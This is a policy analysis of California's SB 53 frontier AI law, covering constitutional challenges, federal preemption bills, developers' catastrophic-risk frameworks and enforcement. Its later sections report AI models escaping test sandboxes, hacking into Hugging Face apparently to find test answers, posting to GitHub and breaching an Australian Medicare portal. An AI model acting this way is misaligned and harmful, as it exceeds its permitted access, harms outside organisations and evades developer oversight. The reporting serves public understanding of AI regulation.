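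### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not obstruct such commerce, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

Courts apply the dormant Commerce Clause most strictly to discrimination. A state generally may not favour its own businesses over outside competitors. If Wisconsin taxed only cheese made in other states, a court would almost certainly strike the tax down.

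Courts can strike down a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if it burdens interstate trade too much. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona rather than at a plant 31 miles away in California. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000, mainly so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower, holding that a neutral law stands unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

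Some lawyers also argued that a state may never control conduct beyond its borders. They relied on cases such as *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), in which the Court struck down a Connecticut law that made brewers promise not to charge more there than in neighbouring states. The law in effect restricted what brewers could charge in Massachusetts. A broad reading of the case would threaten any state law that changes what companies do elsewhere, including any law that produces a California effect.

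### The pork producers' case

The Supreme Court considered the broad reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a challenge to Proposition 12, California's law on housing for breeding pigs. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate, since it applied equally to Californian farms. They argued that it controlled farming in other states, which supply nearly all of California's pork, and that it would raise farmers' costs by about 9 per cent for little local benefit.

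All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, noted that many ordinary laws have such effects. State income taxes lead people and companies to move, for example, and environmental laws influence where manufacturers build. He interpreted the beer case and others like it as being about discrimination.

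The justices split on the *Pike* test:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Can courts weigh the economic burden of a law like this against its moral and health benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate trade? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |

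The producers had a majority on each question but lost, because only four justices agreed with them on both. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for those four, would have let the case continue. He emphasised that farmers might have to convert barns even for pork sold outside California, because packers sell different cuts of one pig in different states. Most of the industry later avoided this by keeping compliant pigs separate.

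SB 53 does well on most of these points. It imposes the same duties on a developer in Austin as on one in San Francisco, so a discrimination claim would be weak. A court that applied the *Pike* test would compare the cost of producing some documents and reports with the benefit of preventing mass deaths. Keeping the promises in a framework may cost a developer much more, but the developer decides what to promise. Even the four dissenters in *Ross* might not find a substantial burden here.

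But *Ross* does not settle how far SB 53 reaches. Proposition 12 restricts sales in California, and it affects an Iowa farm only because the farmer wants to sell there. Gorsuch distinguished such laws from an Illinois law on company takeovers, which directly regulated out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to Illinois. A state law that does this is still legally vulnerable.

### Developers in Texas, Washington state and China

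SB 53 does not specify what connection to California a developer must have for the law to apply. By contrast, AB 2013, on training data, applies to systems available to Californians, and SB 253, on emissions, applies to companies that do business in the state. The main federal bill also specifies a connection, defining a frontier developer as one operating in interstate or foreign commerce.

Read literally, SB 53 would bind a Texas company that trained a frontier model in Texas, used it only there and had no customers or staff in California. A court probably wouldn't apply the law that broadly, because California's courts presume that the legislature does not mean to regulate conduct outside the state unless it makes that intention clear (*Sullivan v. Oracle*, California Supreme Court, 2011). SB 53's silence about location doesn't make that intention clear, so a judge could interpret the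 law as requiring some connection with California and avoid the constitutional question.

A Texan developer with paying subscribers in California has chosen to serve that market, so a court there can hear a suit related to that business. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California let a Californian shopper sue a Canadian online payments company there over tracking software it had allegedly put on his phone. If the Texan developer lost, California could collect a penalty from its assets in the state. It could also ask a Texan court to enforce the judgment, although the company might invoke an old exception for judgments that punish an offence against another state.

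Such a developer could still challenge particular duties, and its best target might be the duty to regularly summarize risks from internal use. If its engineers in Austin use an unreleased model to write code, no Californian is buying or using that model. California could reply that Californians could still die if a model escaped its developer's control in Austin or helped someone make a biological weapon. No court appears to have decided the question.

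Microsoft, in Washington state, would have less room to object because it has large offices as well as customers in California. California's power over companies based there is also limited. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the same appeals court considered a law that gave artists 5 per cent of the resale price of their work if the seller lived in California. The court held that the state could not apply the law to a sale in New York merely because the seller lived in California. SB 53 is easier to defend if a San Francisco company challenges it, because much of what it regulates, such as writing a framework and guarding model weights, happens at the company's offices.

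California would struggle most to enforce SB 53 against a Chinese developer. If one passed the computing threshold and offered its model to Californians through an app, a Californian court could probably hear the case. But a company with no American assets could ignore the penalty, since countries rarely enforce each other's fines, and SB 53 gives the state no procedure for blocking the app. If the developer only posted its model's weights online for anyone to download, its connection with California would be even weaker.

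A state law can also be struck down for interfering with foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a California law that required insurers operating in the state to disclose details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The Court held that the law interfered with the president's diplomacy over Holocaust claims. A Chinese developer could rely on the case against a state AI law if the United States were negotiating with China over AI safety, but a Texan developer could not.

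### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment protects companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient when a state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, but the requirement must serve a legitimate purpose without being unduly burdensome. Courts usually demand a much stronger justification for a law that makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

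California lost on this point in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A state law, AB 587, required social media companies to report to the attorney general how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and how they moderated such posts. X argued that this forced it to take public positions on political controversies. The appeals court agreed that these requirements were probably unconstitutional. It suggested that the state could instead have asked whether a company moderated certain categories, without making it define them. California agreed in a February 2025 settlement not to enforce the disputed provisions.

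The same court had ruled against California a few weeks earlier in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). Its children's privacy law required online businesses to write reports on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the state was making companies judge which lawful content was harmful and then reduce children's access to it.

Most of SB 53's transparency report is well within the lenient standard. A model's release date, supported languages and intended uses are plain facts about a product. The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more open to challenge, because they require a developer to judge its own model, and people disagree about how likely such catastrophes are. But a developer that reports whether its model can help make nerve agents is describing a technical property of its product, and does not have to say which political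 opinions count as extremism. The developer also chooses its own thresholds and may redact sensitive details. These differences should help California, though a court that saw the summaries as opinions could apply the stricter standard.

Musk's AI company, xAI, already made these arguments against AB 2013 when it sued in December 2025. It claimed that the required summaries of training data would expose trade secrets without compensation and compel speech, and that the law was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block the law while the case continued. That ruling was preliminary, and a later court could rule differently.

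By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI is also the clearest case of a company covered by SB 53, yet it challenged AB 2013. One explanation is that SB 53 requires documents that the large developers had mostly started publishing already, whereas a list of data sources could help a competitor or someone suing over copyright.

If a court struck down SB 53's publication duties, developers might keep publishing the documents because customers or the EU's rules require them. But California could no longer punish a developer for withdrawing them.

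### The executive order

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered obstructive. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Under the order, some states could lose certain federal broadband funds. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

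An executive order alone can't cancel a state law. The federal government needs a statute, a valid regulation based on one, or a constitutional argument that persuades a court. After *Ross*, an argument based only on SB 53's effects in other states would probably fail. The Justice Department would also have to show that the law injures the federal government, which it failed to do when it sued over California's egg rules. A communications agency's authority to regulate AI models is doubtful.

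The task force appears not to have sued over SB 53. The order singles out a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, which it says may force models to produce false results. SB 53 doesn't regulate what a model outputs, so it is a less attractive target for the administration. States have not been much deterred. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president's warning.

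### The June draft: three years of preemption

Congress has much more power than the president to preempt, or displace, state law. It can set a floor, a national minimum that leaves stricter state rules in force, or a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more. The first serious attempt at a general ban on state AI regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. The proposal included no federal safety rules to replace state rules.

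In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a discussion draft that combined federal rules for frontier AI with a temporary block on some state laws. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), opens with a title on the governance of frontier AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required developers above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million to publish frameworks. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use.

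Accounts conflicted on what this meant for SB 53. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the frontier laws. But a document from Trahan's office described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", and as Roll Call observed, the bill did not distinguish federalizing the laws from preempting them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the language could preempt all three. The view that it could preempt SB 53 is more convincing, since SB 53 plainly regulates how companies develop models.

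The draft would also preempt state laws that deal with matters other than catastrophic risk. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, listed AB 2013 and part of a Californian law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video among the laws the draft would preempt. The office argued that AB 2013 burdened start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest laboratories, and that transparency duties should apply to frontier developers.

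LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, thought the draft was the best federal attempt so far but that Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The sponsors moved in that direction the next month.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Much of it matches SB 53, including the computing threshold, the catastrophic-risk thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the three-month schedule for summaries of internal use. It also adds provisions that SB 53 lacks.

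| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with heavier duties | More than $500 million in revenue the previous year | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Outside checks | None required | Yearly audits, plus continuing assessment of the very largest developers by a licensed body |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
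| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Who can sue for penalties | California's attorney general | The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |

Because the penalty accrues daily, a developer that withheld a required report for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. Breaking an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring prison sentences of up to ten years. The revenue test would also cover a laboratory that spends heavily on research but sells little.

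If Congress passed the bill, an enforceable frontier AI law would cover people in every state for the first time. Ohio's attorney general, who has no role under SB 53, could opt in, receive incident reports and sue. California's rules would have spread de jure to the whole country in a stronger form, but California could no longer enforce its own version.

#### What would remain of SB 53

The bill bars any state from adopting or enforcing a law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. "New" could mean any obligation that federal law does not impose, or only obligations that states create after the bill passes, in which case SB 53 would survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, but a court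 might put more weight on the text than on a sponsor's summary.

California would probably keep its whistleblower protections, because they concern what employees may reveal, while the bill's first area covers disclosures by developers. This matters because the federal bill has no equivalent, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises it for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. AB 2013 would probably survive as well, because the general summary of training data it requires is not about catastrophic risk.

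The sponsors narrowed the clause in response to criticism. Lori Trahan's office says the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption but still wanted improvements, according to another of the sponsors' releases (reproduced by Capitol Releases). These endorsements come from the sponsors' publicity, so they are a poor guide to wider opinion.

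ARI remained opposed to the preemption clause, partly because state laws would lose their force immediately and permanently, while the federal system of outside assessors would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support part of this complaint. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to create a channel for incident reports, so for up to six months California could not require reports and the federal government might have no way to receive them. The very largest developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the department licensed the first one.

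### The November revision and the Senate talks

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to her press release as reprinted by Targeted News Service. The revision would make the federal rule a minimum standard, so California could keep SB 53 or strengthen it. A company that wanted one set of practices nationwide would again have to follow the strictest state's law.

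California's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than a federal one of 72 hours, so it would add nothing for an incident that both laws covered. But a developer might still have to send California a separate report. Depending on its final wording, a federal floor could preserve that duty as an additional protection or remove it as duplication.

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a September Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. The bill would override state AI laws and give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in court. The negotiators were Republican majority leader John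 Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not yet published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether SB 53 would survive in any form.

### A floor or a ceiling

Supporters of a ceiling want one set of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Californian Democrat and co-sponsor, praised the act's uniform standards as an alternative to fifty different state laws. A ceiling can also be defended on democratic grounds, because if a Californian law determines how companies treat users in Ohio, Ohioans cannot vote out the legislators who made it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh raised a similar concern in *Ross*, warning that large states could use access to their markets to impose their policy preferences on others. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons experts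 that states lack, so it is better placed to receive reports about biological weapons.

A developer can usually comply with several similar state laws at little cost by meeting the strictest version of each duty, so the burden of having several laws is easy to exaggerate. This approach fails if states make incompatible demands. If one state required a developer to publish the results of a dangerous-capability test and another prohibited publishing them, the developer could not obey both laws, and only Congress or a court could resolve the conflict.

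ARI argues that SB 53 is too weak to be the federal standard. It cites the lack of verification and points out that the law sets no minimum for what a framework must achieve. A developer could publish a framework stating that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. SB 53 itself doesn't require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use, and the law provides no emergency power.

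These faults are less serious in a state law that the legislature can amend than in a federal ceiling. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, as ARI observes, while Congress can take years to change a law even when most members want the change. A federal ceiling modelled on SB 53 would apply California's first attempt nationwide and prevent the state from improving it. ARI's president, Brad Carson, made the same objection to the June draft, telling Roll Call that it turned the current floor of state law into a federal ceiling.

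The FRONTIER Act addresses several of these criticisms. It requires audits, lets the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and allows emergency orders. According to a summary from Lori Trahan's office, the department could also raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, which would cover fewer companies and models, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers keep building very capable models with less than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic did in 2026, a regulator would need to lower the computing threshold to keep those models covered. Under a federal ceiling, California could not step in and require safety disclosures for them.

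The remaining issue is how to assess whether a model is safe enough to release. Under the federal bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. ARI objects that developers would make this judgment first, despite having a strong commercial reason to release. Assessors could criticise that judgment and the Secretary could intervene if a catastrophe seemed imminent, but a state could not require an independent assessment before release.

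None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The July version of the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then take the majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The parties do not divide neatly on preemption, since Democrats helped write both House bills and the Senate draft. But the new majority will have more say over whether the next version sets a floor or a ceiling for state laws.

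## What AI developers have done since the law took effect

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft all have public frameworks for catastrophic risk, and none is known to keep a separate one for California. SB 53 may not be the reason for this apparent uniformity, because all six had published a framework before it passed and European rules pushed them in the same direction. So far, the law has most clearly affected the wording and legal status of the frameworks. There is little evidence that it changed how any developer tests or safeguards its models. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, SB 53 apparently did not require a report.

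### The published frameworks

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects and dates the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. The table uses those dates for the six developers that SB 53 most likely covers.

| Developer | First public framework | Most relevant document since the law passed | Connection to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025, revised three times by July 2026 | Written for SB 53 and other legal requirements |
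| OpenAI | December 2023 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Names California's law and the EU's code |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Update of a voluntary policy |
| Meta | February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 7 April 2026 | Update of a voluntary policy |
| xAI | February 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 December 2025, revised 30 June 2026 | Title close to the statute's own term |
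| Microsoft | February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, revised February 2026 | Revision notes mention "regulatory obligations" |

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said it would use a new document as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it now describes as voluntary.

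OpenAI took longer, announcing its document almost five months after the law took effect (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as the framework that California requires. It is also OpenAI's public summary of the safety framework required by the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept its earlier policy, the Preparedness Framework, alongside the new one.

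OpenAI's framework covers every model that meets either California's definition or the EU's, so it includes models below SB 53's computing threshold. It does not distinguish between Californians and other Americans. One OpenAI company is responsible for complying with SB 53 "for covered models in the United States", and an Irish subsidiary for complying with the European code. This is strong evidence of uniform compliance within the country, at least in OpenAI's written policy.

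OpenAI separates some duties by jurisdiction. It promises to update a safety report if the grounds for judging a model safe have been seriously undermined, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. This may make no practical difference for a model sold in both the EU and California, because there is only one report to update. But it shows that a developer can tie a promise to one law and not another, even when the model is the same everywhere.

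The connection to California is less clear for the other four. xAI gave its policy a title close to the statute's term, "frontier AI framework", two days before the law took effect. Microsoft attributes one change to regulation in its notes but does not say whose. Google DeepMind and Meta revised their policies in April 2026, but the dates alone do not show whether California's law influenced them. Some of the policies' central promises would be hard to limit to one state in any case. Meta, for example, says it will not release a model it considers high-risk unless it has strong evidence that its safeguards work. It makes that decision once for each model, so people in other states benefit too.

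### Other reasons to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. According to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*, 16 companies committed at the AI Seoul Summit later that month to develop and publish frameworks for severe risks. Their deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs that day or in the week before. State Senator Scott Wiener did not add a framework requirement to SB 53 until July, so the Seoul commitments explain these three frameworks much better than SB 53 does.

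Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before it passed, though it preferred a federal law. It later said that much of its compliance framework had evolved from practices it had followed for years. Continuing those practices is not a California effect, because they predate the law.

The effects of the European code are harder to separate from those of SB 53. The code came out in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, and it requires signatories to keep a safety framework and review it at least every twelve months. OpenAI wanted one set of documents to satisfy several governments. In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs asked California to give credit for following other governments' frameworks.

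A few details do point specifically to California:

- OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. These are the four crimes in SB 53.
- OpenAI also uses SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion in damage, although its wording mentions only deaths where the statute also counts serious injuries.
- Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to publish material changes with a justification within 30 days. The European code requires an explanation of changes too, but the deadline it sets is five business days, for sending the update to the EU's AI Office.

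Other details come from Europe. Both companies include harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. This is one of the European code's main risks but is not in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic added risk levels for it in March 2026. An American reading either document therefore sees promises shaped by both California and the EU, much as Bradford would predict for firms that cannot easily separate their markets.

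The publication dates also suggest that developers were responding to California's law. Anthropic and xAI both published new documents in the last two weeks of December 2025, which fits California's start date and no European one. xAI's June 2026 revision seems closer to the European rules. It replaced a numerical limit, which required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, with a general process for judging whether each "systemic risk" (the EU's term) is acceptable.

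Legal requirements can also lead a company to lower its voluntary standards. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which it described in its notes as aligning with regulatory obligations. California and the EU both require a yearly review, so either requirement could have prompted the change, though Microsoft was free to keep the stricter schedule.

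### Have developers kept their commitments?

When Anthropic announced its framework, it argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition intensified. If so, that would be a California effect of some importance, even though the commitments predate the law. The best evidence so far, from Zhu's study, is not encouraging.

Zhu divided seven developers' frameworks into individual commitments and traced 710 of them, including newly added ones, across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it affected something such as the commitment's scope, its strength or what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Zhu then checked whether the developer's own explanation of the revision was enough for a reader to learn what had changed and in which direction.

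Developers published an explanation for eight of the twelve revisions. xAI made the other four and published no explanation for them. The eight explained revisions contained 392 material changes, and developers did not clearly announce 64 per cent of these. For 34 per cent of the 392, the developer mentioned the general subject but not the particular change or its direction. For another 30 per cent, it did not mention the change at all.

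Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If those are counted as changes, the share falls to just under half.

The five revisions by likely covered developers since January 2026 vary a great deal:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
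|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Microsoft (February) | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta (April) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind (April) | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI (June) | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Anthropic and xAI account for most of the weakened commitments. Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments than they weakened, and Meta added far more than it strengthened or weakened. Each change counts equally, whether it alters a minor reporting procedure or removes a promise to stop training.

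Some of the changes were significant. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities got ahead of its security. Under the February 2026 version, it promises to delay development as needed only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic announced this change openly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. The edition current in July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Some of these changes began before SB 53, but the law did not reverse them.

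#### Why the law did not prevent this

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. Anthropic did not have to meet those conditions for its Responsible Scaling Policy, because it uses a different document to comply. A developer with two documents can put modest promises in the one that California enforces and more ambitious ones in the other. OpenAI describes its arrangement in roughly these terms, with the new framework for "baseline legal requirements" and the Preparedness Framework also covering practices that go further. California could still penalise a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk in either document, but it probably could not penalise a developer just for breaking a voluntary promise.

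This arrangement also limits the use of Zhu's figures for judging SB 53. Developers did not clearly announce 60 per cent of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five after it. The increase is weak evidence that the law failed to improve disclosure, because the largest revision in the second group was to a policy that the law probably does not govern. The group also includes Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover, although removing it barely changes the result. Zhu does not draw a causal conclusion from so few revisions.

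xAI's June revision is a more direct test, since it changed the document whose title follows the statute. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no published explanation. If this is xAI's framework under SB 53, and if the changes together amount to a "material modification", the company owed the public a justification within 30 days. Zhu's definition of a material change applies to single commitments, however, and the statute does not define its own term, so the study cannot establish a violation.

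Anthropic publishes a list of changes with its compliance framework, but the list is hard to use. In one entry from June 2026, the company says it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader cannot tell from this whether the threshold became stricter. Comparing the old and new texts would show that, but Zhu found that the earlier versions were no longer on Anthropic's website. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it makes the framework stricter or looser. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most revisions of its voluntary policy, though not for the large one in February.

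#### How reliable the figures are

One of Anthropic's Claude AI models first coded the documents, and Zhu then reviewed the uncertain and disputed cases. Claude models also ran all the reliability checks. No second person coded the documents independently, and Zhu had designed the categories and knew the hypothesis.

The checks support some results more than others. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments and nearly always agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went. Agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were between "announced" and "partly announced". When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes not clearly announced stayed fairly stable, moving from 67 to 64 per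 cent, but the share that developers did not mention at all fell from 53 to 30 per cent.

There is also a possible conflict of interest that these checks could not detect. Anthropic's models judged all the changes for which a developer had published an explanation, and about two-fifths of those changes came from Anthropic's own policy. If Claude models tend to interpret Anthropic's explanations too favorably, their judgments would match and still be wrong. Human coders could test for this bias, since Zhu has published the materials.

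Counting commitments, however accurately, does not measure how good a framework is. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, in what Zhu considers the most thorough assessment to date. Such a score covers only the promises in place at the time and becomes outdated as soon as a developer revises them. It also does not measure whether the developer keeps its promises, which matters most for people in other states.

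### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test system, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers to the test. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

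This seems like the kind of event that a frontier AI law should bring to the state's attention. Yet it does not clearly fit any of SB 53's four descriptions of a critical safety incident. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt, and the harm fell far short of a catastrophe. The remaining description covers a model deceiving its developer, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

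KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But a lawyer could argue that the exception covers only the behaviour a test is meant to provoke, and OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking and did not intend the models to escape. Even if that argument succeeded, California would have to show that the models used deception against OpenAI's controls and that this demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk before the incident would be reportable.

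OpenAI may have had to mention the incident in one of its regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, although it is unclear whether testing counts as use. The public learned what happened because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them, since the law did not require them to report any.

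#### Who is told

Even when an incident is reportable, the developer would normally report it only to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 does not require the developer to notify the company attacked by its model.

California could stop receiving some reports. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the state's emergency office can designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute if it is at least substantially equivalent to California's, even if the federal rule does not send reports to California. A developer could then comply with California's law by reporting only to the federal government.

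The attorneys general of fifteen other states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, had to rely on press articles and Hugging Face's own report in their letter to OpenAI dated 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, told it to preserve eleven categories of documents, and asked it to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. The letter did not mention SB 53, which none of these states can enforce.

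Their request also shows how state demands could conflict. SB 53 expects developers to assess whether their models could carry out serious cyberattacks, which is hard to do well without asking a model to try. OpenAI cannot run such a test for California and cancel it for Texas, so if a Texas court ordered the tests to stop, Texas would be the strictest state and would set the rule for the country instead of California.

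SB 53 does not require developers to report incidents to foreign governments either. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government was not told until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even if the breach had been reportable under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report it to California rather than Australia.

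### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, about a month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. According to Constantin, it was the first major laboratory to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

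OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover another escape that OpenAI disclosed the same week, in which a model got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. On its face, it also would not cover a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without reaching anyone else's data. Regulators might want to hear about both kinds of incident, because they can be early signs of a more serious loss of control.

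The request fits Vogel's account of firms that come to want strict rules. OpenAI had already faced the embarrassment of disclosure, and a legal duty would make its competitors disclose too. It may also have thought that the rule was right, or that some new rule was inevitable and helping to write it was the better option. The public record does not show which motive mattered most.

If California adopted these amendments, the monitoring would very likely cover models for the whole country, because a developer trains and tests a model before it has any users.

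### Enforcement

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required additional safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

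Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not think the wording was ambiguous at all.

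California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public penalty appears to have followed. OpenAI wrote the rule that critics said it had broken, and it responded by explaining what the rule had meant. Other disputes will raise the same problem. A court would not have to accept a developer's explanation of its own rule, but vague drafting makes it easier for the developer to persuade the court.

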